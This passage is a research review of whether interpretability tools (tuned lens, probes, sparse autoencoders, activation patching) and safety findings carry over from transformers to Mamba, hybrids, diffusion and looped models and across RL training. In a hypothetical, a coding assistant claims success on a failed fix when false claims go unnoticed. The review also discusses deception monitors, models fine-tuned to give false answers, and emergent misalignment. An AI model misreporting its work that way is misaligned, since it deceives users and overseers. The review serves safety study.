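The tuned lens is a way to read which next token a model favours partway through its layers. It worked in Mamba and RWKV, and the reason is unusually clear. In all these models each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so if hₗ is the stream's vector before layer l, the vector after the last layer is

h_final = hₗ + (the updates from layer l and every later layer)

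The model normalises this vector and multiplies it by an output matrix to score every possible next token. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the same two steps to hₗ alone, as if the later layers added nothing. The tuned lens first replaces hₗ with Aₗhₗ + bₗ. Researchers train the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ to make the result match the model's final prediction. This corrects for the part of the later updates that a linear formula can predict from hₗ.

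This procedure does not depend on how a layer computes its update, so it can be applied unchanged to models that use a recurrent state instead of attention. Paulo and colleagues trained lenses for three sizes of Mamba and one of RWKV, all trained on the same text as the transformers used for comparison. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

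The results were similar except in Mamba's early layers, where the lenses tended to return the token the model had just read and were much worse than RWKV's at predicting the next one. Mamba uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so a vector that has barely changed since the input decodes to the input token. This is a small design choice that a transformer could also make.

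The lens therefore carried over because the models share a component, and its success is not evidence that they learned similar representations. This explanation also limits where the lens can be expected to work. Modern transformers, Mamba and RWKV normalise before each layer's computation, which leaves the running sum intact. The original 2017 transformer normalised after each addition, and Paulo and colleagues are unsure whether the lens would work there. The lens may thus transfer more easily to a recurrent model than to some transformers.

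### Probes for knowledge that a model doesn't report

The third method is meant to find correct answers that a model represents but doesn't give. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks so that the models answered truthfully when a prompt mentioned Alice and made systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. The researchers trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes could identify the correct answers to hard questions with Bob.

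A probe built from the difference between two averages scored 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A logistic regression probe scored 0.76 and 0.69. The first probe succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks in both models. It scored 0.98 in Mamba and 0.97 in BTLM on sentiment, and close to chance in both on two of the arithmetic tasks. On one of those two, neither model did much better than chance even when it was supposed to answer truthfully, so a probe had little knowledge to find. The largest difference was on science questions, where the first probe scored 0.91 in Mamba and 0.67 in BTLM.

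They also built a detector that flags a prompt if the probes' readings across all layers are unlike those for easy truthful answers. The detector was slightly worse at separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's in Mamba (0.76 to 0.82, depending on the probe) than in BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

The probing method worked in both architectures, which is evidence that models of either kind can represent the truth separately from the answers they give. However, Paulo and colleagues trained the models to give false answers when a particular name appeared in the prompt. A model that learned to mislead people to reach some goal might represent the truth differently, whatever its architecture.

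### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, tested whether a transformer and a Mamba model contain the same features. They chose two small models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, that share a tokenizer, a training dataset and the same activation vector length. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer, and ran a million tokens of web text through both models. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most with its own.

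The average best correlation was 0.74. To interpret this number, they repeated the search under easier conditions:

| Where they searched for matches to Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia model trained from a different seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Wang and colleagues used autoencoders to compare the features of Pythia and Mamba. Two sets of autoencoders trained on the same model had a similarity score of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. The score fell to 0.76 between two Pythia models with different seeds, and only slightly further, to 0.74, between Pythia and Mamba. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba above 0.95, and more than 60% matched about as well in Mamba as in the other Pythia model. Matching features were also at similar relative depths, so a feature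 in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually had its match near layer 12 of Mamba's 24. The researchers found support for the same conclusions in RWKV.

When they compared individual neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity. Mamba has no exact equivalent of a transformer's neurons, so they used the outputs of its activation functions.

The gap of 0.02 may slightly understate the effect of architecture. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so the search covered 589,824 candidate features in Mamba and 294,912 in the second Pythia model. Searching more candidates produces a higher best match by chance, but Mamba's advantage is probably small because features in neighbouring layers often resemble each other. The gap is also an average, and it varied between features. For one feature in ten, the correlation with Mamba was either more than 0.22 lower or more than 0.14 higher than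 the correlation with the second Pythia model.

### Simple features matched best

The closest matches were mostly features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. For more complex features, the correlation with the best match was typically between 0.3 and 0.8. To check this pattern, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each feature's complexity from the ten passages that activated it most. Features with higher ratings tended to match less well. GPT-4o could not identify an interpretation for most features whose best correlation was below about 0.2.

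Wang and colleagues found that matched pairs of complex features responded to the same theme, but with different strengths on particular passages. This matters for safety because the concepts that safety researchers care about are complex. Whether a token is a comma has a clear answer, but two detectors of deception could respond most strongly to different cases. A monitor with a fixed threshold would then flag different conversations in the two models.

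Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, which are transformers that differ only in their seed, so architecture isn't the main reason for the weaker matches. Transfer is therefore already difficult between two such models, and moving from a transformer to Mamba adds little to the difficulty. Models of this size are too weak to show whether a feature for something like deception would have a counterpart in another model.

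The experiment narrows down why the features converge. Mamba has no attention layers, so attention can't be necessary for the features it shares with Pythia. Both models have a residual stream and learned from the same text, and either could be responsible. A mechanism similar to attention could also be responsible, because Ali and colleagues (2024) found that Mamba's state updates implicitly weight earlier tokens much as attention does. The two architectures may therefore differ less than they appear to.

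### The induction circuit, one position late

Wang and colleagues also tested a claim about a mechanism, the induction circuit. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again. In a transformer, an induction head can find B because an earlier attention head has copied information about A to B's position.

To find the equivalent in Mamba, they ran the model on a text containing B and on the same text with B replaced by another token. They then copied activations from one run to the other, one component at a time, and measured how much the probability score for B fell. Almost all the effect came from the recurrent state in layer 17, with a weaker contribution from layer 20. The information entered that state through a short convolution, a component that mixes each token with the few before it.

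Both models therefore combine a token with its predecessor, store the pair and look the pair up when its first token recurs. But Mamba stores the pair at the token after B rather than at B. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in a preliminary look at a second task. They don't know why it occurs, since Mamba could in principle store the information immediately.

A tool that copies a transformer method exactly can fail on Mamba because Mamba stores the information one token later. When Wang and colleagues replaced the input to layer 17's state at the token after B, the score for B fell sharply, but replacing it at other positions made no substantial difference. A researcher who checked only the position of B, where a transformer keeps the information, could have concluded that Mamba has no such circuit. The algorithm carried over to a different location, as with the attention heads that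 Trott compared across Pythia models. The comparison between Mamba and transformers is qualitative and covers one small Mamba model, so it doesn't measure how alike the two circuits are.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models keep the transformer's layers but fill in masked tokens over many passes, and every position can use the text on both sides of it. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two of these models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary language models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

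Diffusion models raise two questions that don't arise for ordinary models. The first is which positions to record, since in each pass some tokens are visible and others are still masked. The researchers trained separate autoencoders for visible and masked positions. The second is when to steer. An ordinary model computes each position once, while a diffusion model recomputes all of them in every pass, so the researchers added the steering vector again each time.

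After these changes, the autoencoders reconstructed activations well, and another language model could describe many of the features and use the descriptions to predict where they would be active. Steering with the features often worked better than in the ordinary models. The *DLM-Scope* score rises when text contains more of the intended concept and falls when it becomes less fluent. In the deepest layer tested, the better Dream autoencoder scored 0.38 and Qwen's scored −0.02. Dream also scored higher at four of the other five depths, usually by a much smaller margin. Both models were steered with the same range of strengths, but Dream was steered in each of 30 passes, and this repetition might account for some of its advantage.

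The autoencoders differed in one important way when their reconstructions replaced the models' original activations. In Dream's early layers, the replacement improved the model's text predictions when the autoencoder used few features at a time. This effect was absent or much weaker in Qwen. Researchers usually test an autoencoder this way to measure how much worse the predictions become, and a small decline suggests that the reconstruction kept the information the model needs.

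This makes the check harder to interpret, because an autoencoder that improves predictions has changed the computation instead of copying it, and the improvement could hide a loss of information elsewhere. Someone who applied the usual check unchanged would rate these autoencoders highly, possibly for the wrong reason. The reconstruction may be removing noise that comes from the masks, but *DLM-Scope* does not establish a cause.

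Unlike models that write from left to right, diffusion models can fill in tokens in different orders. On 800 school mathematics questions, the diffusion model Dream answered 8% correctly when it filled positions at random, and 56% or 59% when it started with the positions it was most confident about, depending on how it measured confidence. In the more accurate runs, features in the deep layers kept changing after a token was final, because tokens filled in later could still influence them. In a left-to-right model, a position's activations depend only on the text up to that point and don't change afterwards. A probe on a diffusion model could therefore give one reading when a word appears and another ten passes later, and researchers would have to decide which to trust.

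*DLM-Scope* also tests whether autoencoders carry over, though only within one architecture. Those trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well in its instruction-tuned version as autoencoders trained on that version, except in the deepest layer.

### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Many recent models combine attention with recurrent layers, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts. In these hybrids, attention layers store an entry for every earlier token in a key–value cache, while recurrent layers compress the text into a state of fixed size. Tools developed for transformers cover only the cache, so researchers have had to design new experiments to study the recurrent state.

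*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested two hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, by having them read a passage, deleting either the attention cache or the recurrent state, and then asking a question. With only the attention cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up a value or an item in a list. With only the recurrent state, their accuracy fell to zero. Instructions showed the opposite pattern. When the passage told the models to answer only in a certain language, they kept 70% to 80% of their usual compliance with only the recurrent state, and about 1% with only the attention cache.

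In one test, the passage asked for answers in French. A model with only the attention cache replied in English to a greeting, but when asked which language it was supposed to use, it correctly named French. The cache held the instruction, but the model didn't follow it without the recurrent state.

Deleting one memory puts the model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, which might by itself explain some of the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention cache from one passage with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first passage in the language requested in the second. This test is better evidence because neither memory was empty.

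If safety instructions work like instructions about language, a monitor that reads only the attention cache could detect a rule that the model no longer follows. Afendulev and colleagues tested languages and personas, not safety rules, so this remains to be checked. A pure transformer could not have this form of the problem because it has no second memory.

The results also show that findings about one kind of layer may not carry over to models that combine it with other kinds. Afendulev and colleagues note that models made only of recurrent layers can recall at least some specific items, yet the recurrent state in their hybrids recalled none. A researcher who had studied only Mamba would have expected the Mamba layers in Falcon-H1 to recall more than they did.

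### Where hybrids retrieve facts

Some researchers have suggested that retrieval in hybrid models happens only in attention, and *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tested this hypothesis. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found that attention and recurrent layers in Qwen3.5 differed in degree. Removing attention did more damage to answering questions from a text, while removing the recurrent layers did more damage to predicting text in general.

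Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, traced retrieval step by step in twelve models, both hybrids and ordinary transformers. For example, if a story states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first retrieve the name "Alice" and then use it to look up the garden. They copied the activation vector at the last token of one story into the same layer of another story, where Alice was somewhere else. If the vector encodes the name, the model should answer with Alice's location in the second story, and it largely did.

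The experiment uses activation patching, a standard method for studying transformers. Both stories run through the same model, so the experiment needs no translation between models. In every model, the name had its greatest influence just before a layer with attention turned it into an answer. In hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, the recurrent layers carried the name forward until an attention layer could use it. The procedure is therefore similar across the designs, although the hybrids have far fewer layers in which to do the lookup. In Nemotron-H, only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention, but they accounted for 95% of the conversion from name to answer.

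Kale and colleagues also found that, in all twelve models, a linear probe could still read the name after it had lost its influence on the answer. In three hybrids, the name had no effect at all once the last attention layer had used it. A probe after that layer would detect the name reliably, but editing the name there would not change the answer. Researchers see the same difference between reading and steering in ordinary transformers, and here they can identify the layer where the difference begins.

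However, the recurrent layers do more than carry information. In four of the seven hybrids tested, writing a different fact into the recurrent memory after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. This can be consistent with the complete failure of recall that Afendulev and colleagues observed, because they counted only correct replies. If an answer has a 10% chance, multiplying its odds by 2.7 raises the chance to about 23%, which usually wouldn't change the model's reply.

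Kale and colleagues could not predict from architecture or training which hybrids would retrieve facts this way, so anyone with a new hybrid would have to run the test again. In terms of the four-premise argument, they found a structure that some of the models share but not its cause.

### Looped models

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before producing an output. This lets it use more computation on a hard problem without more weights. Researchers can record its activations as they would in any transformer, but an interpretability tool fitted to activations from the second pass may not work on those from the tenth.

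*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examines models that run the same block of layers repeatedly. The activations after each layer of the block often settle towards a fixed point, a vector that another pass through the block leaves unchanged. For example, if each pass halves a number and adds 3, then starting from 0 gives 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and the values approach 6. Each layer in the block tends to have a different fixed point, so the model ends up repeating the same cycle of activations. Within a cycle, its processing often resembles that of an ordinary model from first layer to last. Once the cycle is stable, a probe fitted at one layer should give nearly the same reading at that layer in every later pass, though it may not work at other layers.

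Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, had less success with Huginn-3.5B, a looped transformer. They looked for signs that the model works through a problem step by step inside its loops, such as favouring the token for an intermediate result before the token for the final answer, but found little evidence of this. What they could read from the activations also varied sharply with the layer and the decoding method.

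This could mean that the model reasons in steps the tools can't read, which would be a failure of transfer, or that it doesn't reason in steps, so the tools had nothing to find. Lu and colleagues also report that extra loops improved Huginn's performance only slightly and left it far behind models that write their reasoning out, which makes the second interpretation more plausible. A looped model that gained a lot from extra loops would be a better test.

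### Reasoning in hidden states

Models that reason in hidden states feed vectors back to themselves at a reserved stretch of positions instead of writing tokens. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses findings about the structure of these vectors to intervene while such a model generates its answer, and reports that this improves accuracy without further training. Researchers can therefore still record the hidden states and affect the model's answers by changing them.

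Models that reason in vectors don't write out their reasoning, so overseers can't read it and researchers can't use it to label training data for probes. With an ordinary model, researchers can build a probe for "the model is checking its work" by finding the sentences where the model writes that it is checking and recording the activations there. With a model that reasons in vectors, they could instead set problems whose intermediate steps they already know and look for those steps, as Lu and colleagues did, but this works only for kinds of reasoning they can anticipate.

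A probe from an ordinary model might also misread the vectors, because it was trained only on single tokens. When a model writes a token, it picks one option, and the next step starts from that token's vector. If the model instead feeds a vector back directly, that vector doesn't have to match any token and could represent several options at once.

### What the trials had in common

Mixture-of-experts layers change much less of the transformer but make circuits harder to trace. Barez and colleagues note that such a layer can have from 8 to 256 or more experts. A router that picks two of eight experts has 28 possible combinations in one layer, while one that picks eight of 256 has about 400 trillion. Each additional layer multiplies the number of possible routes through the model. Researchers can still study the routes a particular input takes, but they can't check every possible route.

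All these language models have a residual stream and learned to predict tokens in human text. No trial removed either feature, so we can't tell from the results which one is responsible for what the models share. The results give us reason to expect that methods will carry over to the next design that keeps both features, but they are much weaker evidence about a design that drops one.

The evidence is also uneven across the four kinds of safety result. Researchers built their probes, steering vectors and autoencoders in the same architecture where they used them, so none of these trials shows that a vector from a transformer works in Mamba or in a diffusion model. The chat versions of BTLM and Mamba would be a natural pair for testing this, because they share their training text and differ mainly in design. The trials also didn't test whether findings about training, such as the persistence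 of backdoors, hold outside transformers.

| Design change | What it shares with a standard transformer | What transferred | What did not transfer, or needed rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state in place of attention (Mamba, RWKV) | Residual stream, next-token prediction, training text | Methods: steering, the tuned lens, probes and sparse autoencoders. Claims: many features and the induction algorithm | Matches between single neurons; the position where the induction circuit stores information. Complex features matched less closely, as they do between transformers |
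| Attention mixed with recurrent layers (hybrids) | Residual stream and some attention layers | Methods: probes and activation patching. Claim: attention does most of the retrieval | Experiments on the recurrent memory had to be new; recall in purely recurrent models did not predict recall in hybrids |
| Many positions filled in over repeated passes (diffusion models) | Residual stream and attention | Methods: sparse autoencoders and steering, after changes to both | The usual check on autoencoders; a single lasting set of activations for each token |
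| The same layers used repeatedly (looped models) | Transformer layers | Claim: each loop often processes text as an ordinary model does | Consistent readings across layers and decoding methods in Huginn |
| Vectors fed back instead of written steps (hidden-state reasoning) | Transformer layers and a written final answer | Methods: recording and changing hidden states | Written reasoning, both for oversight and for labelling examples |
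| Many small sub-networks with a router (mixture of experts) | Residual stream and attention | Method: activation patching, though its results are harder to interpret | A search through all possible circuits |

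## Changes of training, and whether goals converge as concepts do

Every language model in the architecture trials learned by predicting human text, so the trials changed how the models compute but left most of what they had to learn the same. A new training regime can change what models have to learn, and the evidence so far suggests that this matters more than changing the architecture. Replacing a transformer with Mamba barely lowered the average feature match when the text and the objective stayed the same. Among Mahner and colleagues' image networks that shared one architecture, the type of task accounted for most of the variation in how widely their dimensions recurred. The two results measure different things, but neither suggests that architecture is the main risk to transfer.

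### Prediction and reward

A model predicts varied text better if it represents whatever shapes that text, such as people, places and events. Training scores two such models against the same next tokens, which pushes them towards the same predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Two models can get the same reward by doing different things.

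Some participants in online alignment forums argue that this weakens the case for convergence. Training a model on its own outputs can reinforce early accidents. Suppose two strategies earn equal reward and the model starts out using each half the time. If the first batch happens to include more successes with one, training makes that strategy more common, so the next batch contains still more of it, and the equal rewards don't correct the imbalance. These participants also cite reports from AI developers that repeating reinforcement learning with the same data and a new random seed gives a model a slightly different personality. They accept that models trained mainly by prediction converge, but expect that convergence to matter less as reinforcement learning takes up more of the computation.

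An experiment on small networks supports part of this argument. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks with the same architecture to navigate a maze shown as an image. One was trained with DQN, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Both solved the maze but represented its locations differently.

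The DQN network gave similar representations to locations that are equivalent under a symmetry of the maze. For example, in a two-by-two grid with the goal at the top right, the top left and bottom right squares are equivalent because each is one step from the goal, although the step goes right from the first and up from the second. The PPO network gave similar representations to locations with the same best action. These groupings overlap little, since only 5% of the pairs with the same best action are also equivalent by symmetry.

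DQN also learns from stored experience, while PPO learns only from the network's current behaviour. To find out which difference mattered, Halvagal and colleagues trained another network with SARSA, which learns from current behaviour, like PPO, but estimates values, like DQN. Its representations resembled the DQN network's, so in this maze the objective shaped the representation much more than whether the data came from current behaviour. The forum argument may therefore be right that reinforcement learning can reduce convergence, but it may overstate the effect of training a model on its own outputs.

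Training objectives can affect representations even without reinforcement learning. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves for an idealised model that learners with different contrastive objectives learn the same order of distances between inputs, but not the same distances. If one learner places three inputs at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth, another might place them at 1, 4 and 9. The two would have the same neighbours, but a rotation could not carry a probe from one to the other without error. Several of the theory's predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet its assumptions, so this is a possible effect of changing the objective but not necessarily the usual one.

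### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Unlike the maze networks, language models start reinforcement learning with representations they have already learned from text. *PRISM* (2026) measured how much these representations change in three models of 8 billion parameters, two transformers and the hybrid Nemotron-H. The models first went through mid-training, a further stage of training before reinforcement learning. The researchers ran the same texts through each model before and after reinforcement learning and computed CKA at every layer. The table gives the lowest score at any layer on school mathematics prompts, along with the share of harder mathematics problems the models solved.

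| Model | Lowest CKA, before and after reinforcement learning | Problems solved before | Problems solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.9997 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.9996 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.9993 | 61.6% | 83.0% |

In the two models whose weights the researchers compared, reinforcement learning changed only about 5% of the weights by more than 1%, while mid-training changed over 90% of them by that much. Mid-training also altered the representations much more. On mathematics prompts, CKA between Nemotron-H before and after mid-training fell to about 0.41 in one late layer. The forum argument would lead us to expect reinforcement learning to alter the representations more, because mid-training resembles prediction on new data.

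However, the table shows that CKA can miss changes that matter. LLaMA-3.1 solved half again as many problems after reinforcement learning, yet its CKA score barely changed. Suppose a representation has 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and training erases one of them. CKA between the old and new versions is √(999/1000), or 0.9995, which is about what *PRISM* measured. Reinforcement learning could therefore remove a direction that a safety tool depends on without noticeably lowering the score. In addition, the test texts were encyclopedia articles, web pages and mathematics problems, and a direction for deception may hardly vary across them.

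Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, studied such directions specifically. They further trained four chat models on mathematics or programming. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example solutions. Others learned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. They then tested the models on safety, factual accuracy, sycophancy and other aspects of alignment.

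Supervised fine-tuning changed the test results by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning by 1.53. By a statistical test with a margin of 5 points, 18 of 60 results had shifted after supervised fine-tuning and 3 after reinforcement learning. For seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, Elcock and colleagues also measured the distance between the average activations for examples with and without the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning shrank several of these distances, while reinforcement learning largely preserved them. Correlations between changes in distance and changes in behaviour ranged from 0.57 to 0.95 in absolute value.

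These results don't establish that an old probe would still work, because the distance between two averages can stay the same even if the direction from one to the other rotates. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) points out that GRPO, the reinforcement learning method Elcock and colleagues used, updates all of a model's parameters and doesn't guarantee in advance that a direction will stay fixed. Researchers could easily check by applying the old probe to the new model without refitting it.

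*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) makes another comparison using crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that learn one dictionary of features for two models at once. It reports that most features were about equally strong in the base model and its fine-tuned version, after either supervised or reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. Features specific to one model were rare, but their distribution differed markedly between the two methods. If a disposition depends on a few such features, knowing that most features are shared would not be reassuring.

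### Why reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain why reinforcement learning might change a model so little. Suppose a question has two equally correct answers, and a model gives the first with probability 0.90, the second with probability 0.09 and a wrong answer with probability 0.01. Reinforcement learning samples from the model, so it mostly reinforces the first answer. If it removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio between the two correct answers the same, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old is only 0.01. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always give the second answer would push the divergence towards 2.4, although both models would then answer correctly every time.

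They tested this on language models learning mathematics, science questions and tool use, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. At the same level of new skill, models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. The divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, explaining 71% of the variance in the language models and 96% in a small image network. In the small network, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore came from staying close to the original predictions, which other methods can also do.

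The forum argument and *RL's Razor* both start from the fact that a model learns from its own samples, and their conclusions are compatible. Learning from its own samples keeps a model near its starting point, so it mostly retains the concepts it learned from text. But when several behaviours earn equal reward, chance can still determine which one the model favours. Two models that converged during pretraining would then still have similar concepts but differ in some of their behaviours.

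This holds only while reinforcement learning makes small changes to a pretrained model. When xAI introduced Grok 4 in 2025, it said the model had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The language-model experiments above were far smaller and rewarded success on tasks such as mathematics, programming, science questions and tool use. Elcock and colleagues note that flawed rewards can still produce sycophancy and deception. A system trained mainly by reinforcement learning from the start would be more like the maze networks, whose representations depended on the objective.

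### The same concept with different goals

Even if all future systems represent honesty in the same way, they may not all be honest. Suppose two coding assistants, A and B, have failed to fix a program and must either admit it or claim success. Both have a direction that has the value 1 when a reply would mislead the user and 0 when it would not. Both estimate how much approval each reply will earn. A subtracts the direction's value from the estimated approval before choosing a reply, while B considers only approval.

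| Reply | Expected approval | Misleading? | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the failure | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Claim success | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

A admits the failure and B claims success. A probe for misleading replies would work equally well in both, and researchers could carry it from one to the other. A steering vector would not carry over, because changing the reading would affect A's choice but not B's. The probe could still alert an overseer that B's reply is misleading, but the overseer could not use the probe's accuracy to predict which reply B will choose.

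Their behaviour in training may not reveal the difference either. If the training environment always catches false claims, claiming success might earn an approval of only 0.1, and both assistants would admit the failure every time. They would behave differently only after deployment, when some false claims go unnoticed.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that this problem is general, because networks that perform equally well on their training data can compute their answers differently and so behave differently elsewhere. They use a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how learners choose among such solutions. For a Bayesian learner with n training examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

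nℓ + λ log n

where ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simpler, misaligned one, but its λ is 10 higher. With 10,000 examples, the misaligned solution costs 10 more in loss and saves 92 in complexity, so the learner prefers it. With a million examples, it costs 1,000 more and saves only 138, so the learner prefers the intended solution. The preference switches at about 117,000 examples. If both solutions fit the data equally well, as the two assistants do in training, more data never helps, and the learner always prefers the simpler one.

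Real networks learn by gradient descent, so the formula is only a guide to what they will do. It also doesn't establish that misaligned solutions are simpler.

### Alignment by default

Some researchers expect the intended solution to be the simple one, a possibility Wentworth has called "alignment by default". If human values, or something close to them, are a natural latent, a model will learn to represent them just by predicting what people write. Training it to behave well then only has to connect its choices to a concept it already has, which may take a much smaller change than learning some other rule that fits the same examples.

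The argument assumes that pretraining produces the right concept in a form that later training can easily use. Convergence would support this premise, because if many models form the same concept, the next one probably will too. The argument also assumes that the training signal selects that concept over its rivals, and that the model keeps pursuing it through later training and in situations unlike those it trained on. Convergence of concepts does not directly support these last two premises.

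The second of the three is the hardest to establish. A model that predicts human text also learns what people approve of, and raters sometimes approve of the wrong thing. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 comparisons between replies, and in 30 of them the raters preferred a confident falsehood to an honest admission of ignorance. A model that pursues honesty agrees with 970 of the comparisons, while one that pursues the raters' approval agrees with all 1,000. The model already had both concepts from pretraining, so its understanding of honesty doesn't give honesty an advantage over approval as a goal.

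Some defenders of the idea suggest identifying the right concept by finding what the representations of several models, or of models and people, have in common. This would filter out the quirks of individual models but not the concept of approval, which the models would presumably also share.

### One misaligned direction or several

Emergent misalignment gives some evidence about whether training selects existing concepts. If it does, fine-tuning on different narrow sets of bad examples might activate the same general disposition, one that the model already represents. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found signs of this. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), they extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different harmful datasets, and the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Random directions in a space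 with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0.

Li and colleagues tested this on a wider range of data. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, consistent with the earlier result, but the similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Changing the format alone also changed the direction. In a Qwen model, the directions from medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

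Some of the low similarities could be due to noise, because changing the format also made fine-tuning less effective, and a model that seldom misbehaves gives researchers fewer bad responses to average. Noise is a less likely explanation for the increase in misalignment. Li and colleagues also found that they could predict, before any fine-tuning, where misalignment would appear. The further a prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations, the less misaligned the response tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spread more evenly across subjects than across tasks. A model trained to tutor badly also tutored badly in other subjects, but the effect was much weaker when the task changed. These findings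 suggest that fine-tuning teaches something narrower than a general disposition to do harm.

Within one format, the shared structure includes attention heads as well as directions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. In each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how much each head moved the original model's activations towards that version's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Random top fives would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

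Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's. The share of misaligned responses fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers left the rates at 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. Moving the three shared heads' outputs from one version to another restored between 59% and 119% of their original effect on which response the model favoured. The generation test used only nine prompts. They also selected all the example responses from the medical version, which may have made the three directions look more alike.

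These three versions also started from the same weights. If a head in the original model already influenced how harmful its advice was, each round of fine-tuning could have adjusted that head even if models have no general tendency to converge. To rule this out, researchers would have to find corresponding heads or directions in separately pretrained models, and Syed's attempt to carry a misalignment direction between model families was inconclusive. The results are also mixed evidence for alignment by default. They suggest that training can build on structures a model already has, but here those structures produced bad behaviour.

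### Traits that pass only between related models

Subliminal learning shows more directly how much can depend on a shared starting point. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a teacher model is told, for example, to love cats, and then continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference transfers only when the teacher and student start from the same model, or nearly the same one.

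A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ that gives the teacher the trait. If the matrix J describes how each output on the number sequences responds to each weight, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small step of gradient descent to reduce this difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The inner product of that change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher along Δ, whatever the data are about. If the student had a different starting point, the difference between its weights and the teacher's would be mostly unrelated to the trait, and imitating the teacher's numbers would not particularly push the student toward it.

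An unrelated student doesn't pick up the trait, as it would if all language models connected liking cats with number sequences in the same way. This suggests that some of what a model learns about a disposition is specific to its own weights. The experiment is still compatible with unrelated models sharing the concept of a cat.

The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices that are added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how complex a change they can make. In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards the figure was 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. At rank 32, the figure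 fell to 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instruction that had been present during fine-tuning.

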